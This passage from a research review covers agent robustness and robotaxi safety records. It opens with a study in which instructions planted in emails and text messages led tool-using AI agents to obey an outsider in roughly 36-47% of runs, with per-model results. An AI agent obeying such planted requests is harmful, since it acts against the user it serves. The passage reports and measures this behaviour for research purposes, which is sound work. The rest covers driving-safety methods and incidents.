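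The effect also varied with placement. An injected instruction reduced successes by 3.6% in an email and by 24.3% in a text message. The ranking of the four hazards is therefore specific to the messages and apps tested.

### Stronger models

Lia and Dipta emphasise that the strongest models lost the most. The five with the highest clean success rates lost an average of 46.7 percentage points, compared with 24.5 for the five with the lowest. As a proportion of their clean success rates, however, the weakest five lost more (56%) than the strongest five (50%).

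Stronger models also encountered more hazards because they read more of the user's messages. In the combined version, the five strongest models read the acquaintance's request in about 96% of runs, and the five weakest in about 56%. When they had read it, the two groups obeyed at similar rates, 43% for the strongest and 47% for the weakest.

| Model | Clean | Authority only | Fault only | All four |
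|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 96.6% | 45.6% | 96.2% | 56.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% | 32.8% | 79.1% | 29.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 92.4% | 35.4% | 88.2% | 45.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 92.4% | 24.9% | 76.7% | 27.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 90.8% | 66.7% | 91.0% | 72.5% |
| Mean of all 16 | 69.5% | 37.7% | 56.6% | 31.3% |

GPT-6 Astra is the main exception. It lost only 18.3 points with all four hazards present, and it obeyed the acquaintance in 20% of the runs in which it read the request. Other models with similar clean scores lost two or three times as many points, so the weakness is not an inevitable result of capability. Failed writes, the fault hazard, had almost no effect on GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1 but lowered the scores of GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash by between 13 and 16 points.

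Xu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *AgentPerturb*, also found that scores on unaltered tasks predict robustness poorly. They gave ten recent models 50 professional and software tasks and removed information, added irrelevant material or inserted errors. Every model's score fell. The three most capable models lost less than half as much as the others on average, though with only ten models the trend was not statistically significant. Hunyuan-3-High and Qwen3.8-Max had the same score on one set of unaltered tasks, but Hunyuan-3-High lost 15.5% of it when the tasks were altered and Qwen3.8-Max lost 43.1%.

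### Four hazards together

Four models did better with all four hazards than with the authority hazard alone. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, succeeded on 45.6% of tasks with the authority hazard alone and 56.0% with all four. This may be because the two figures cover different sets of tasks, since some tasks could not include every hazard. The authority version exists for 603 tasks and the combined version for 618.

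The difference is too small to explain the result. Even if Claude Fable 5.1 passed all 15 extra tasks, removing them would lower its combined score only from 56.0% to 54.9%, still more than nine points above its score with authority alone. The advantages of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, 10.4 and 5.8 points, would also shrink by little more than one point at most. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the extra tasks could account for up to 1.8 points of its 2.6-point advantage. It ran each task only once, so chance could easily explain the rest.

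A better explanation is that agents followed the planted requests less often when there were several of them. Across the 16 models, agents followed the acquaintance's request in 43.1% of runs with authority alone and in 36.5% of runs in the combined version. Among runs in which Claude Fable 5.1 read the request, its rate fell from 56% to 37%. Perhaps reading an obviously suspicious email makes an agent less likely to follow the next one, but Lia and Dipta did not test this.

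The hazards also overlapped. The losses from the four single-hazard versions add up to 67.3 points, but the loss from the combined version was 38.2, since a task that fails because of one hazard cannot fail again because of another.

Combining hazards did produce some new failures. Of the failures the grader flagged in combined runs, 18.9% did not appear in any of the matching single-hazard runs. This figure is an upper bound because Lia and Dipta matched runs by attempt number, comparing a model's second attempt at the combined version with its second attempt at each of the others. Agents behave differently from one attempt to the next, so some of these failures would have appeared with a single hazard on another try. Even a much lower figure would be a problem for developers who test hazards one at a time.

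### Surprises taken from the agent's own assumptions

Lv and colleagues, like Lia and Dipta, chose their hazards in advance. The researchers already knew about a reversed lookup that was new to the agent, so these experiments test whether agents are prepared and do not contain unknown unknowns. Failures are still some evidence about how agents handle unforeseen hazards, because a hazard that an agent has never practised is equally new to it whether or not a researcher has thought of it. Successes are weaker evidence, because an agent that does well after practice has shown only that it can handle hazards somebody thought to include.

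*When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) relies less on a prepared list to test agents that type commands into a computer. GPT-5.5 first solves a task. A program built on the same model then examines the successful runs for assumptions they depended on, such as that the agent can write to a certain folder. The program changes the computer so that one of those assumptions is false, and keeps the change only if the old solution fails and a revised one works. No person has to think of the hazard, but the method still searches within four broad categories. It also discards any change that GPT-5.5 cannot overcome, so the test excludes the hardest ones.

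The test covered seven models. On the largest set of tasks, mean success fell from 84.1% to 53.4%. Telling the agents in advance what had changed recovered about 72% of the loss, so a large part of the difficulty was working out what was wrong. GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20 both recognised the change in about 80% of runs, but GPT-5.5 then revised its approach in 77.5% of runs and Grok 4.20 in only 47.1%. The SAIL-ON programme also found that detecting a novelty does not ensure a good response to it.

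Singh and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, using several methods. These included GRPO, the standard method here, which Lv and colleagues also used for their reinforcement agent, and ECHO, a newer alternative.

| Training | Original tasks | Changed tasks | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 7.1% | 20% |
| GRPO, original tasks only | 56.9% | 11.1% | 20% |
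| ECHO, original tasks only | 68.7% | 26.3% | 38% |
| GRPO, half the tasks changed | 59.8% | 29.5% | 49% |

Ordinary GRPO training widened the performance gap between original and changed tasks from 29.2 to 45.8 points. But the model kept about 20% of its successes on the changed tasks both before and after training, so it did not become more fragile relative to its skill. With ECHO, that share nearly doubled, even though the model never practised on a changed task. These results qualify the finding of Lv and colleagues, because training in a closed world can leave an agent's robustness unchanged or even improve it, depending on the method.

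Practice on changed tasks helped more, raising success on unseen changed tasks from 11.1% to 29.5% without reducing performance on the original tasks. But the same program generated the surprises for both training and testing, so the model had the advantage of having practised on similar ones. On a second, harder set of tasks, with surprises from the same program, success on changed tasks rose only from 2.7% to 5.0%.

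## Training on generated and oversampled hazards

Developers who cannot wait for rare hazards to occur can generate them. Amos-Binks and colleagues proposed doing this for testing. They were doubtful about training on generated hazards because they thought training on adversarial examples improves a system only on the data set those examples come from. Car developers now use generated hazards for both testing and training.

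### Keeping only the dangerous moments

The variance theorem of Liu and Feng implies that a training program can ignore ordinary cases and still get the right gradient on average. In 2023, Feng, Sun and colleagues turned this into a working method in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*. In their experiments, they train the traffic around a self-driving car rather than the car itself. The traffic learns to cause crashes so that the car's weaknesses show up sooner.

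A simulated drive consists of steps a tenth of a second long. For each step, the program estimates the risk of a crash within a short period, such as the next second. It deletes the steps without such a risk, joins the rest and trains only on those. In one example, a vehicle cuts in and forces the car to brake. After 2.8 seconds without danger, another vehicle changes lane from behind and there is a crash. Deleting the 28 harmless steps lets the reward for the crash pass directly back to the cut-in that made it possible.

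Feng and colleagues first had a neural network control the eight vehicles nearest the car on a three-lane motorway, and gave it a reward of 20 for every crash. Their method discarded 99.3% of the steps from the training data, including every step of 80.5% of the drives. The network learned to cause crashes, while an otherwise identical network that trained on all the steps made no progress.

They then used the method to measure how often a car crashes. The traffic behaves naturally, except that one vehicle occasionally makes a hostile move at a well-chosen moment, and the program gives each resulting crash less weight to correct for the added hostility. On a simulated two-lane motorway, estimating the crash rate to within about 30% took 190 million drives in natural traffic and 91,000 in the trained traffic, roughly 2,100 times fewer. With a real Lincoln surrounded by virtual vehicles, an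 estimate took 156 drives on one test track and 117 on another, compared with more than 20 million on each in natural traffic.

That speeds up testing, but it does not make the car safer until somebody fixes the faults the tests find. The later study from Liu's group is more direct evidence for the remedy because it trained the car itself on crashes and near misses. According to University of Michigan Engineering, Liu says such training has a "seesaw problem", in which engineers train the system on simulated variations of a fault they have found, and later another side of the same fault or a completely new one appears.

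The trained traffic also covers only part of what can go wrong. Feng and colleagues' method varies moving objects and road geometry, which are two of the six layers in a standard scheme for describing driving scenes. It can produce a reckless lane change on a roundabout, but not black ice or a broken traffic light. They suggest adding layers such as weather by collecting large amounts of natural data on them, but this brings back the original problem that rare conditions seldom appear in natural data.

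### Weighting the worst outcomes

Developers can also leave the data alone and change what the program minimises. Investors have long used a measure called conditional value at risk, or CVaR, which is the average of the worst outcomes. Glassner, Gispan and colleagues (2019), in *Closing the gap towards end-to-end autonomous vehicle system*, define it for a loss L as

CVaR_α(L) = E[L | L > ν_α]

where α is the share of outcomes that count as the worst, and ν_α is the threshold that separates them from the rest.

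A driving policy with losses of 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 5, 20 and 70 over ten drives has a mean loss of 10. With α = 20%, its CVaR is the mean of the two largest losses, (20 + 70)/2 = 45. A more cautious policy loses 12 on every drive because it is slow, so its mean loss and CVaR are both 12. Minimising the mean therefore selects the original policy (10 against 12), while minimising CVaR selects the cautious one (12 against 45).

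Setting α to 100% gives the ordinary mean, and setting it to 10% here leaves only the single worst drive. *RCSP* (2026), which applies the measure to robot navigation, argues for a value in between. A robot that plans for its worst simulated future may brake, hesitate or take a long detour because of one rare result.

To train with CVaR, the program runs a batch of cases, ranks their losses and uses only the gradients from cases whose losses exceed the threshold. Glassner and colleagues tried this on a network that had learned to drive in a racing simulator by imitating a programmed expert. Most of its training data showed straight road, and it did poorly on bends and around parked cars. After one more pass through the data, using only the worst 10% of losses, collisions fell from 0.83 per 100 miles to none, but the network's predictions became moderately worse on easy cases.

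Glassner and colleagues report more than 480 miles of driving without a collision. At the previous rate, that distance would have included about four collisions, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But the average American driver crashes about once in 500,000 miles, according to the figure Feng and colleagues use, and 480 miles without a collision is almost no evidence about hazards that rare. Most of the improvement came earlier, from changes to what the network predicted, which reduced the rate from 183 collisions per 100 miles.

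CVaR does less for very rare hazards than its definition suggests. Averaging over the worst 10% of cases multiplies the weight of each by ten, so a one-in-a-million hazard is weighted as if it occurred once in 100,000 cases. In a batch of 1,000 cases, the worst 100 will nearly always be difficult but ordinary ones, so CVaR helps with rare hazards only if the data contains enough of them.

### Learned simulators

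In *World Models as Adversaries*, Nie, Mei and colleagues (2026) generated hazards to train an existing driving program, Plan-R1. They took a neural network that predicts how the surrounding traffic will move and retrained it so that it could also control one or two of the vehicles as attackers. To measure how much an attacker contributed, they replayed the scene with that vehicle behaving normally and compared the results. They then froze the attackers and trained Plan-R1 against them. The training objective used conditional value at risk (CVaR) to give more weight to the attacks Plan-R1 handled worst, and it also penalised any loss of skill in normal traffic.

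They tested the result in simulation on nuPlan, a benchmark built from recorded urban driving. The table compares the full method with versions that each leave out one part, and higher scores are better.

| Training | Hard scenes | Randomly chosen scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Plan-R1, before attack training | 77.45 | 90.04 |
| Full method | 80.05 | 90.71 |
| Without CVaR | 77.40 | 90.55 |
| Without protection of normal driving | 80.20 | 88.60 |

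The attacks brought no gain on hard scenes without CVaR. When the protective term was removed, the program still improved on hard scenes but became worse than the original in ordinary ones. The full method's gain of 2.6 points is modest but well above the standard deviation of 0.4 between training runs.

Long-tail scenes remained difficult after attack training. The InterPlan benchmark adds awkward interactions to nuPlan's recorded scenes. Repeating the recorded human driver's path scores 94 on nuPlan's random scenes but only 15 on InterPlan, so a planner cannot do well there by copying that path. On InterPlan's long-tail portion, attack training raised the learned planner's score from 34.89 to 40.70, which closed about half of the gap to a planner with handwritten rules that scored 45.93.

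These attackers can only move vehicles, but other simulators generate the whole scene, including the car's sensor readings. According to *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026), simulators that reconstruct recorded streets look realistic but render novel scenes poorly, because the recordings limit them. Waymo (2026) addresses this limit with its World Model, which builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind system that generates interactive 3D environments. Genie 3 was trained on a large, varied collection of videos, so it can depict things that Waymo's cars have never recorded. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant, a car-sized tumbleweed and a pedestrian dressed as a Tyrannosaurus rex.

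Engineers can control the World Model by describing a scene in words, by rearranging the road and its users, or by changing what the car does. The last option lets them replay a real encounter in which the car gave way and check whether it could safely have gone ahead. The World Model can also convert an ordinary dashcam video into the camera and lidar data that a Waymo car would have received in the same place. (Lidar measures distance with laser pulses.)

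Waymo also has a source of real mistakes from which to generate variations. *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025) describes Waymo's "Critic", a set of models that search driving logs for problematic situations. Together, the Critic and the World Model could run much of the loop that Amos-Binks and colleagues sketched in 2022. Waymo's announcement of the World Model shows what the model can generate, but includes no measurement of whether the generated scenes make the cars safer.

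### ImageNet-A

Some researchers collect hard cases instead of generating them. In 2019 Dan Hendrycks and co-authors released ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 natural photographs in 200 categories. They gathered many more photographs and kept the ones that ResNet-50, a standard image classifier of the time, got wrong. Nobody had altered the pictures to deceive a machine, but other classifiers also got only around 2% of them right.

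OpenAI's CLIP, which learned from 400 million captioned pictures from the web, scored 77% on ImageNet-A in 2021, and Google's CoCa scored about 90% in 2022. Neither model had trained specifically on ImageNet-A's hard cases. Much broader training removed most of a weakness that older classifiers had shared, which is evidence that a system can learn to handle hard cases without being trained on them specifically.

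A set of hard examples goes out of date because it is built from the mistakes of particular models. ImageNet-A contains the mistakes of a 2019 classifier, so a newer model that scores 90% on it no longer makes most of those mistakes. The newer model's own mistakes are mostly on other pictures, which someone has to find. Amos-Binks and colleagues criticized hard-example sets as static and laborious to curate. Adapting a generator to each new model takes less work.

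### Distorted frequencies and damaged skills

A system trained on manufactured hazards encounters them far more often than they naturally occur. In the traffic that Feng and colleagues trained, the car crashed in about one drive in 300, compared with one in 6 million in natural traffic. They scale the crashes down to get a correct crash rate. A car that learned to drive in such traffic without a similar correction would overestimate how often other drivers endanger it.

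For example, suppose one in 1,000 vehicles that drift towards the car's lane goes on to cut in. Braking does 1 unit of harm, and failing to brake for a real cut-in does 100. Braking is then worthwhile only if the chance of a cut-in is above 1%, so the car should carry on and keep watching. If half of the drifting vehicles in training cut in, the car will learn to brake every time, which endangers whoever is behind it on a busy motorway. Liu and Feng warn in their preprint that overestimating dangerous behaviour makes a car too cautious and underestimating it leads to unexpected failures.

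The usual correction is to weight each training case by its real frequency divided by its frequency in training. Here a cut-in would get a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, and a harmless drift a weight of about 2. But this requires an estimate of the real frequency, which Feng and colleagues can get from recorded driving. Recordings include hardly any elephants on the road, so an engineer has to guess how often they occur, and a guess ten times too high gives those cases ten times too much weight.

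Hazard training can also damage unrelated skills, as the unprotected version in Nie and colleagues' experiment shows. *Lamarck's Driving School* (2026) warns that generators that search for the highest collision rate may bias training towards worst cases without revealing which kinds of practice bring lasting improvement.

Guan and Li (2026), in *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving*, attribute part of the damage to training on whole scenarios. A scenario that ends in a crash contains moments that the car was already handling well, and may contain others at which no action could have prevented the crash. Training on either kind teaches the car nothing useful and may spoil behaviour that worked. At other moments, the car's usual policy leads to a crash but a different action would bring it back to safety. Guan and Li leave the original network unchanged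 and train a correction that switches on only at these recoverable moments. Across 1,708 nuPlan scenarios, safety incidents fell by 48% and driving performance was largely unaffected.

There is also a proof that the corrected car stays safe after any disturbance from which recovery is possible, but it assumes exact knowledge of which moments are recoverable. In practice, neural networks estimate this, and their estimates are likely to be least reliable in situations unlike their training data.

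### Recombination and its limits

A generator can only recombine what its makers thought of or its data contains. The attackers in Nie and colleagues' work choose from a fixed set of movements learned from recorded traffic, so they can block a lane but cannot drop a load of steel pipes. Waymo's World Model draws on far more data, but an engineer still has to think of a hazard, such as an elephant, to request it. Amos-Binks and colleagues' proposal has the same limit because it starts from cases that someone has already noticed.

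Defenders of the remedy can reply that most of what looks new on the road is a new combination of familiar things, like the truck carrying traffic lights. 200 familiar objects make 19,900 possible pairs. With ten positions for each object and ten kinds of weather, that makes almost 20 million scenes. No fleet will record them all, but a generator can sample from them without anyone thinking of each one. The car may not need to have trained on the exact scene if enough variety teaches it a general rule, such as slowing down for any large object it cannot identify.

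Experiments with narrow practice are evidence against the last step. Lv and colleagues' tool-using agents improved most on the kind of hazard they had practised, and Go programs learned to defend the positions they had trained on but lost to variations. Results on ImageNet-A point the other way, since broad training helped where practice on particular cases might not have. The difference suggests that a generator helps mainly through the variety of its scenes, and that training on many different faults is more useful than training on many versions of one fault.

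Variety does not help if the simulation is wrong, and errors are hardest to find where data are missing. One of Waymo's generated scenes is a tropical street covered in snow. A generator can learn from video what snow looks like, but it can learn little about how well tyres grip it. Generated lidar data have a similar problem. The World Model learned about elephants from video, and Waymo then trained it to convert what it had learned into lidar data. Engineers can compare a generated lorry with millions of recorded ones, but they have few recorded elephants, if any. If the generated elephant reflects the laser wrongly, the car may learn to detect a pattern that real elephants do not produce.

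The behaviour of other people is also difficult to simulate. If a dangerous manoeuvre happens once in a million cases, an error of two in a million in its estimated probability can triple its frequency in the simulator, but would hardly change an average measure of realism.

### Comparing generated hazards with later failures

The dispute is partly about how many future hazards are recombinations of present ones, and records of real driving could settle that. A company could freeze its generator and training data, collect every collision, near miss and emergency intervention from the following year, and count how many resemble a scene the generator had already produced. That count alone would be weak evidence, because a generator that produces enough scenes will produce something resembling almost anything.

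A stronger test would train two copies of the driving system on the same recorded data, add the generated hazards to the training of only one, and replay the later failures to both. If recombination covers most of the long tail, the copy trained on generated hazards should do clearly better on failures unlike any in the recorded data. If it does better only on variations of old failures, the sceptics are right about what generators can do. The replay depends on a simulator too, but engineers could check that simulator against the sensor recordings of each real event.

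Feng and colleagues check their crash rates against simulated natural traffic, and Nie and colleagues use benchmark scores. Neither study compares its generated hazards with later failures on real roads, and Waymo's announcement reports no such comparison. Waymo appears to have what this comparison needs: a generator, a system that finds problem cases in its logs, and nearly 200 million driverless miles by February 2026.

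## What robotaxis on public roads show

Robotaxis drive millions of miles a week among hazards that no researcher chose. Crash statistics show how often a fleet does harm, while investigations and recalls show what went wrong in particular cases. These two kinds of evidence give different impressions of Waymo, whose cars have far fewer injury crashes on city streets than human drivers do but repeatedly drove into closed freeway lanes in 2026.

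### Injury crashes on city streets

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares the crashes on those miles, regardless of fault, with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. Its crash figures come from the reports that operators must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. The human figures come from police reports and mileage estimates for the same areas. They exclude freeways and give more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo's cars drive most.

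On this method, Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers. That is 82% fewer, or about 840 fewer crashes. Crashes with a serious injury or a death were 95% fewer, with about 3 where human drivers would have had about 58. The size of the reduction depends on the type of crash:

| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
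| Vehicles colliding at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |

Two features of the comparison favour Waymo. Police never hear of about 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo raises the human rate to account for them. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. Robotaxis are also often empty, so a crash has fewer people to hurt. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found that, among crashes of roughly the severity that police record, 28% of the driverless ones injured somebody, against 66% of those involving human drivers. Counting only robotaxis with passengers raised the 28% to 44%. Waymo responds that its airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes that set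 off an airbag in any vehicle were also 82% less frequent.

Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) reached a similar result with a different method. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the federal reports on 736 crashes of self-driving vehicles from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes that met this standard in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where there were few crashes to count.

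The IIHS study also helps explain the last row of the table. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often. A car can do little about an inattentive driver behind it, so other people's mistakes probably cause many of the remaining crashes.

City streets are an open world, so these results count against a strong reading of Amos-Binks and colleagues' argument. A system that learned largely from data has driven there for years and hurt fewer people than human drivers would have. But the evidence covers only some roads and weather. Analysts caution that the cars keep to urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). None of the five cities gets much snow, and Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets because the company has driven too few freeway miles to compare.

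### Deaths and the rule of three

Deaths are so rare per mile that even a spotless record over a long distance proves little. Suppose that fatal crashes happen independently at a rate of r per mile. The chance of getting through n miles without one is (1 − r)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−rn) when r is small. The largest rate that still leaves a 5% chance of a clean record satisfies

e^(−rn) = 0.05, so rn = ln 20 ≈ 3 and r ≈ 3/n

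Under the statistical rule of three, if a fleet has no fatal crashes in n miles, the 95% upper bound on its fatal crash rate is about 3/n per mile. For 271.3 million miles, the bound is about 1.1 fatal crashes per 100 million miles.

Kalra and Paddock reversed this calculation in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND Corporation report. They started from the American rate of the time, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was no worse. That is slightly more than Waymo had driven by June 2026. They also calculated that measuring a fleet's rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, because that much precision requires about 96 deaths.

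Human drivers' fatality rate has not improved much since 2014. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a range of about 1.1 to 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles since then, with 1.34 in 2022, and the federal estimate for 2024 was 1.20. Even a record with no deaths would therefore be barely enough to show that Waymo's cars kill no more often than the average driver.

The record is not perfect. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crash in the federal reports from July 2021 to December 2024. But in January 2025 a speeding car hit a group of vehicles waiting at a San Francisco traffic light, one of them an empty Waymo, and killed a person. The robotaxi did nothing wrong, but it was involved, and Waymo's method counts crashes regardless of fault. Waymo does not publish a separate count of fatal crashes. It does include them among its three or so crashes with a serious injury or worse,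 which limits how many there can be, unless a police report is missing. The upper bound rises with each one:

| Fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles | 95% upper bound per 100 million miles |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 2.9 |

These are the highest rates compatible with the record, and the true rate could be far lower. The comparison is also slightly biased against Waymo, because if two human drivers collide and one person dies, the national figure rises by only one death although two vehicles were involved. Waymo says it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths.

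The rule also assumes a constant rate, but Waymo keeps changing its software and pools the miles from all its releases. Quartz puts the total at just over 220 million miles through March 2026, which implies that the fleet was then covering about 17 million miles a month. If a release were used for one month without a fatal crash, the upper bound on its fatal-crash rate would be about 18 per 100 million miles, some 15 times the human rate. Miles from older releases are evidence about a new one only if it behaves like them, and one release in 2025 introduced a new fault.

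Waymo has also tried to make up for the shortage of miles by reconstructing fatal crashes that human drivers had in Chandler, Arizona, and simulating its own system in the drivers' place. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are good evidence about how the system handles human mistakes, but they are no evidence about mistakes that only a robotaxi would make, because the original crashes all involved human drivers.

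### Uber and Cruise

The first pedestrian killed by a self-driving car was Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018. The car was an Uber test vehicle with a safety driver. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings on the crash in 2019.

The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software labelled her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time it changed the label, it discarded her earlier positions, so it failed to predict that she was heading into the car's path. It never labelled her as a pedestrian because it was not designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact but then delayed braking for one second. Uber had built in this delay to prevent false alarms from causing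 violent stops. The safety driver was looking at a phone. The NTSB gave the driver's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures among the contributing factors.

People cross roads away from crosswalks every day, so this hazard was common and well known. The design omitted it because nobody at Uber had applied what every driver knows, which makes it an "unknown known" in the Rumsfeld matrix. Uber changed the software and went back to supervised testing, then sold the programme in 2020, and the fix was never tested in a driverless service.

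The Cruise crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 is closer to a real surprise. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which braked hard but struck her. The robotaxi then misclassified the collision as a side impact, so it followed its rule for side impacts and pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. Pedestrians, collisions and pulling over are all familiar, but Cruise had not prepared its cars for a collision that left a person underneath. A scene generator that recombines familiar events might have produced this case.

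Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that they would stay still after such a crash. By then it had lost the regulators' trust, partly because its first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. A California Assembly paper lists Cruise as the only company to have lost its California permits for deployment and driverless testing. Its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, so this fix was never properly tested in driverless service either. Teoh and colleagues remark that these two crashes were enough to shut down their programmes, although they may not be representative of how self-driving cars crash.

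### School buses and a power cut

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. In the autumn of 2025, some of Waymo's cars stopped but set off again too soon. Waymo explained why in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the formal notice of a safety defect. Its cars already followed a rule against blocking priority vehicles such as buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how they predicted the behavior of other road users. After that, the software sometimes treated a car waiting at a school bus as an obstruction and drove it past the bus to get out of the way.

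The hazard was well known, and NHTSA could define it precisely for its investigation as passing a school bus at any stage of loading or unloading, starting when the driver prepares to let children on or off. Waymo failed to foresee how its new prediction method would interact with an old rule.

Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October and sent a fix to all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The company knew of 12 police citations and no collisions. It is less clear whether the fix worked. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that the Austin school district counted five incidents in November after an earlier software update. Some of those cars may not yet have received the fix, which took until 17 November to reach the whole fleet. The NTSB later described a different failure. A Waymo car stopped for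 a bus, other vehicles drove past it, and the car sent a query to a remote human assistant about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant said no, and the car went past too. The fix may have worked as Waymo intended, but children getting off a bus were still exposed to passing robotaxis.

Remote assistance also failed on 20 December 2025, when a power cut turned off traffic lights across a large part of San Francisco. Waymo's cars stopped at dark intersections and blocked traffic, and the company suspended its service. According to Waymo, the cars were designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they passed through more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes sent requests for a remote assistant to confirm that it was safe to go, and so many requests arrived at once that responses were delayed.

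A dark traffic light is a known hazard that Waymo's cars could mostly handle. Hundreds of lights going dark at once is rarer, but still foreseeable in a state with a long history of power cuts. Testing one car at one intersection would not have revealed the problem. Lehman and colleagues warned about this kind of failure, in which many identical agents get into difficulty together. Waymo tried to fix it by telling the cars about regional outages so that they would cross with less hesitation, but only another large outage can show how well that works.

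These two incidents are also relevant to the proofs about agents that ask for help. Plaut and colleagues prove that an agent whose mentor answers whenever it asks can do about as well as that mentor. The robotaxis in San Francisco got their answers too slowly, and the one at the school bus got a wrong answer.

### Closed lanes and police officers

Waymo opened its freeway service to the public in November 2025. By spring 2026, its cars were driving into roadworks. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers the incidents up to May, and *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) covers those of the autumn.

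| Dates in 2026 | Incidents | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six in Phoenix, where cars passed ramp-closure signs and entered planned roadworks | Freeway restrictions until Waymo had improved the cars' awareness of closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes | New freeway restrictions, then a recall of 3,871 cars and a software update from 16 to 29 June |
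| 1 October to 6 November | Eight in closed lanes | Investigation by California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) |
| 9 November | Three in closed lanes | California's freeway ban, a nationwide freeway pause and a recall of 4,488 cars |

Roadworks are among the most predictable hazards on a freeway, because crews plan most closures in advance and mark them with signs and cones. The Phoenix closures were all planned. According to Waymo's recall report, some cars failed to recognise the construction zone, while others entered the closed lane because they gave too much priority to avoiding a different freeway hazard. The June update was meant to correct both problems and to slow the cars down whenever they might be in a construction zone.

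The measures that followed the April incidents did not prevent those in May. Waymo resumed freeway driving on 25 June, and another series of incidents had begun by October. On 5 November three Waymo cars entered an active closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. The next day another tried to overtake Highway Patrol vehicles that were weaving across Interstate 280 to hold traffic back, a manoeuvre known as a traffic break. The car went onto the shoulder, and an officer had to swerve in front of it.

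On 11 November the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" and "recurring incursions" into construction zones (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo pointed out that there had been no injuries or collision on Highway 101. It then stopped driverless freeway rides in its other markets too. Before it lifts the ban, the DMV wants proof that the cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

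Waymo issued two recalls on 20 November. The one over closed lanes had no final remedy by the end of the month, and Waymo kept its cars off freeways as a temporary measure. It had also restricted its service in the spring, after finding that its cars might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on a faster road, a fault described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). While it worked on a permanent fix, it tightened the weather limits on its service and updated its maps. Restrictions like these shrink the operational design domain, the first item in Dietterich's four steps. They work while they are in force, but they don't teach the car to handle floods or cones.

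The other recall concerned cars that did not stay stopped when a police officer directing traffic told them to. Waymo had already updated the software when it filed the notice, and two weeks is too short to judge the result. This hazard was also known in advance, since Hendrycks and colleagues used a traffic officer with a stop sign as an example of the long tail in 2021. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan attributes the difficulty to driving being partly social. An officer's wave can overrule a red light, and the car has to work out who may give the signal and who it is meant for. Traffic breaks are similar. Hogan had never heard of one before moving to California, but slowed down anyway when a police car swerved across the lanes with its lights on.

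Hogan had never seen the manoeuvre but inferred a safe response from general knowledge about police cars, which is a small example of what Amos-Binks and colleagues want from an agent. The Waymo car did not infer a safe response, although traffic breaks are a standard procedure that its designers could have looked up. In some emergencies, regulators can make such inferences unnecessary. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes rules that let officials declare an area off limits during an incident, after which self-driving vehicles must leave it or stay out.

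### Known hazards and conflicting rules

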